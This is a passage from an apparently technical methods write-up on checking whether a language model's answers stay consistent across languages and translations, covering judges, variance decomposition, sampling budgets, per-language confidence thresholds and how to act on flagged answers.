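Dropping unusable replies can distort the results. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, using five question formats. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the time, and Hermes hit the length limit in 32.4% of its replies. These two and a third model had too many missing answers for the main analysis, so its results cover only the five models that nearly always answered. A cross-lingual check should count refusals and truncated replies separately, because a truncated reply usually means only that the length limit was too low.

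Replies in the wrong language should also be counted separately. In a sample that Yeom and colleagues checked by hand, only 61.4% of replies were in the requested language. The models were small, and larger ones probably comply more often.

Converting each answer to a common form once takes less work than having a judge compare every pair, since fifty answers form 1,225 pairs. A program can match option letters, numbers and dates. Free text usually needs a language model as judge, and people should check that judge's decisions in every language. The automated judge that Yeom and colleagues first used marked 66.0% of a sample of multiple-choice answers correct, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. With that judge, Hindi questions would have seemed 3.8 points harder than English ones, but the gap was 19.8 points when a program compared the option letters. A better judge, in the study by Kyriakou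 and colleagues, matched human labels 90.3% of the time and did about equally well in each language.

The procedure scores an answer by its share of matches because even a good judge makes too many mistakes for the check to flag every disagreement. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of matching pairs as different, and the check compares the user's answer with one answer from each of the other nine versions. If the judge's errors are independent, 37% of questions where all ten answers match will show at least one false disagreement.

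The judge's instructions should stay in one language. When Yeom and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, the language of the request affected the confidence the models reported. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones, though the average effect was much smaller.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

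The ten versions of a yes-or-no question might produce results like these:

| Language | Yes answers, first version | Yes answers, second version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Spanish | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Japanese | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Arabic | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hindi | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The model answered both Japanese versions the opposite way from the English ones, so language is the likely cause, unless both translators made the same mistake. Its answers to the Arabic versions contradict each other, so someone who reads Arabic should compare those versions first. In Hindi, the model seems undecided whichever version it gets.

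Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this reasoning to many questions at once. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, each answer is the overall average plus five parts:

| Part | What it means if this part is large |
|---|---|
| Item | Some questions get more yes answers than others in every language |
| Language | The model answers yes more often in some languages, whatever the question |
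| Item by language | Particular questions get different answers in different languages |
| Translation | Two translations into one language get different answers |
| Repetition | One version gets different answers when asked again |

The spread among repeated answers measures the variation from repetition. Any difference between two translations beyond what repetition would produce comes from translation, and any difference between languages beyond what repetition and translation would produce comes from language, either in general or on particular questions. Standard statistical software can estimate all five parts together.

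A cross-lingual check should use a crossed design, in which every question appears in every language. If the Korean set contained harder questions, their difficulty would look like an effect of Korean. The analysis also has to account for this crossing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used 36 prompts that combined six options for one part with six for another. Treating them as 36 unrelated prompts gave a reliability of 0.629, but the correct analysis gave 0.257. Similarly, ten versions of a question in five languages should not be analyzed as ten independent versions.

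Once researchers know the size of each part, they can predict how precise a design will be before paying for it. With L languages, T translations in each and R answers to each translation, the variance of the error in a question's average answer is:

language/L + translation/(L × T) + repetition/(L × T × R)

Each word here stands for the variance from that source, and "language" includes any effect specific to the question. Suppose the variances are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.15, which would fit a question that gets a yes 70% of the time overall. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

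| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 language, 1 wording, 50 answers | 50 | 25.1 |
| 1 language, 10 wordings, 5 answers each | 50 | 21.2 |
| 5 languages, 2 translations, 2 answers each | 20 | 13.2 |
| 5 languages, 2 translations, 5 answers each | 50 | 11.4 |
| 5 languages, 2 translations, 10 answers each | 100 | 10.7 |
| 10 languages, 2 translations, 5 answers each | 100 | 8.1 |

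Doubling the number of languages helps here, while doubling the number of answers hardly does. Hung found a similar pattern with question formats. Going from five repeats to ten raised reliability from 0.348 to 0.378, while going from five formats to ten would raise it to 0.516. Messing recommends estimating the parts from a small pilot because their sizes vary by task.

These standard errors describe how well a design estimates the model's average answer across many languages, which is useful for studying values. For catching factual errors, it matters more whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, and testing that requires questions with known answers.

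### What fifty calls buy

Testing two versions of a question in each of five languages, with five answers to each version, takes 50 calls per question, or 50,000 for a thousand questions, not counting translation and judging.

Fifty calls in one language would measure the model's behaviour in that language more precisely than ten calls in each of five languages. The margin of error on the probability of an answer would be at most about 14 percentage points, compared with 31. The extra precision may not help much in detecting errors. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note in *Verify when Uncertain* that the benefit of repeated sampling levels off after about three to five answers. They also trained a neural network to extract as much as it could from ten answers, and it was only slightly better than the best existing measures. A better check therefore probably needs a new source of information,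 such as paraphrases, other languages or another model.

Sampling answers in several languages isn't always better than sampling them in one. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) compared majority votes on mathematics problems when a fixed number of answers were all in one language or divided among eight. Dividing them made the votes slightly less accurate for Llama 3.1, but more accurate for Qwen2.5 once there were at least 16 answers. A pilot should therefore compare three ways of using the 50 calls: one wording 50 times, ten paraphrases five times each, and the ten versions in five languages.

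### A cheaper version in two stages

Most questions don't need all 50 calls. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues first sampled one model repeatedly. They accepted answers that agreed closely, flagged those that varied widely, and consulted a second model only on the cases in between. Consulting it on 72% to 87% of questions kept 95% of the improvement in AUROC, and consulting it on 40% to 49% kept 70%.

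The same plan works with languages in place of the second model. Suppose the researcher asks the original version of each question five times and makes the other 45 calls only for the 30% of questions with middling agreement. The average number of calls per question falls to 18.5 (5 + 0.3 × 45).

If the model repeats a wrong answer five times, the question passes the first stage and is never asked in another language. A remedy that needs few extra calls is to ask every unanimous question once in each of two other languages, and to run the full check if either answer differs. If 60% of questions are unanimous and a fifth of those get a different answer, the average rises to about 25 calls, which is still half as many as the full check uses.

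### Setting the threshold

The check should score a particular answer, which a measure of overall disagreement can't do. Suppose 30 of the 50 answers are 1992 and 20 are 1986. The divergence between languages is one number for the whole question, whereas the share of the other answers that match is 29 out of 49 for 1992 and 19 out of 49 for 1986.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in ten other ways of estimating confidence. Most gave stable scores when the instructions or the wording of the answer changed, but the scores also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. Standard tests can miss this weakness. In a simulation, a score based only on the question's difficulty was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83. Xia and colleagues worked only in English and left out methods that compare repeated answers, so someone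 still needs to run their tests on a cross-lingual check.

A confidence threshold chosen in English may be too lenient in other languages. For each of 25 models, Du, Nguyen and colleagues found the threshold at which accepted English answers were 95% accurate, then applied it to the same questions in other languages.

| Language and threshold | Accuracy of accepted answers | Share of questions answered |
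|---|---|---|
| English, English threshold | 95% | 85% |
| Tamil, English threshold | 90% | 80% |
| Tamil, its own threshold | 95% | 60% |

Tamil users therefore get either twice as many errors or far fewer answers. The scores in this study were the models' own probabilities, but the share of repeated answers that match could have the same problem, because models' answers are less consistent in some languages than in others.

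Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't take many labelled questions. With 50 per language, accuracy on new questions averaged 93.7%, and with 200 it reached 94.7%, close to the target of 95%. Estimating what share of errors the check catches takes more. If 10% of answers are wrong, 200 questions contain only about 20 errors, and a measured detection rate of 60% could be off by 21 points.

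The labelled questions should resemble what users write. In all 23 comparisons by Du, Nguyen and colleagues, models did better on questions translated by a language model than on human translations of the same questions. On one reading test, accuracy was 97.7% with the machine translation and 94.1% with the human one. A threshold chosen on machine-translated questions may therefore let through more errors than expected.

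### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and the check flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 135 of the 900 right ones. Only 60 of the 195 flagged answers, or 31%, are wrong.

Such a check can still be useful. The 195 flagged answers include 60 errors, while 195 answers chosen at random would include about 20. If the system withholds every flagged answer, it answers 80.5% of questions, and the error rate among the answers it gives falls from 10% to 5%. Reporting only that the check "catches 60% of errors" leaves out the 135 right answers it withheld. Plotting the error rate among answered questions (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage) at every threshold shows both effects. For comparison, the plot should include repeated sampling in one language with the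 same amount of compute.

The value of a flag also depends on how often the model is wrong. With the same detection rates, the results would be:

| Answers that are wrong | Flags that point to an error | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 30% | 63% | 17% |

As models become more accurate, a growing share of flags will be false alarms unless the check improves too. A model's error rate also probably varies by language, so a flag in Urdu may deserve more attention than one in English.

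### Checking questions about values

Without an answer key, the researcher needs a target for stability instead of accuracy, and should set it before seeing the results. One reasonable target is for at least nine of the ten versions to have the same majority answer, counting a refusal as an answer.

A model can miss this target by chance. If it answers yes 70% of the time in every version, the majority of five answers will be no in about 16% of versions, and the model will fall short of nine matching versions about half the time. Four further tests help to explain a failure:

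1. Run the same ten versions again. If the majority answers change about as much between runs as between languages, the model is undecided and language has little to do with it.
2. Commission another translation, and ask about the same value in a different format.
3. Name the audience in every version, for example "someone living in Switzerland", and keep it the same in all languages. If the answers now agree, the model was probably guessing the audience from the language.
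4. Show the model its own conflicting answers.

Changing a question's format can greatly change how a model ranks outcomes. Hung found that models ranked outcomes almost identically when choosing between two of them and when predicting which they would choose, with a correlation of 0.99. Hung also offered models points for accepting an outcome and made the outcome more intense until they refused. The resulting rankings had little or no relation to the models' choices, with correlations of 0.01 when numbers described the intensity and −0.29 when words did. Comparing two good translations of a single survey question would not reveal such a difference.

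Hung estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Reliability here measures how well a test distinguishes the models from one another, so it would be low even if every model held the same firm preference. A researcher interested in one model should report how many versions of the question got the same answer.

For the fourth test, the researcher translates the two conflicting answers into one language and shows them to the model in a new conversation, without mentioning the original languages. The researcher asks whether both answers could be reasonable and, if not, which one the model would keep. The researcher repeats this in each language and with the answers in both orders, to guard against a preference for whichever comes first. If the model answers that it depends on the country, the researcher can name different countries and check whether its answers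 change to match. If the model always keeps the same answer, it prefers that answer when shown both, but people who ask in the other language will still get the opposite one.

### What to do with a flag

When two translations of a question into the same language get different answers, a translator should check the translations before anyone acts on the flag. Otherwise, how to act on the flag depends on the kind of question and how serious a mistake would be.

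If a reliable source exists, looking the fact up is better than asking the model again. The search should include the language in which the fact is most likely documented, such as Hindi for Kreeda Bharti. If the answer depends on a missing detail, such as the country for a legal drinking age, the system can ask the user for it.

When no source is available, the system can decline to answer, or pass the question to a person if a wrong answer could do serious harm. That person should see the translated questions and the answers in each language, since a translation error is often obvious to someone who reads both languages.

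For a date or a quantity, the system could report the range of the model's answers, such as 1986 to 1992. The true value may still lie outside that range if the model makes the same mistake in every language. On a contested question of values, the system can describe the main positions or ask which community's view the user wants. It shouldn't present one language's answer as the model's settled opinion.

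Operators should also look up a random sample of the answers that the check didn't flag. If they review only flagged answers, they will learn how many flags are false but not how many errors the check misses.
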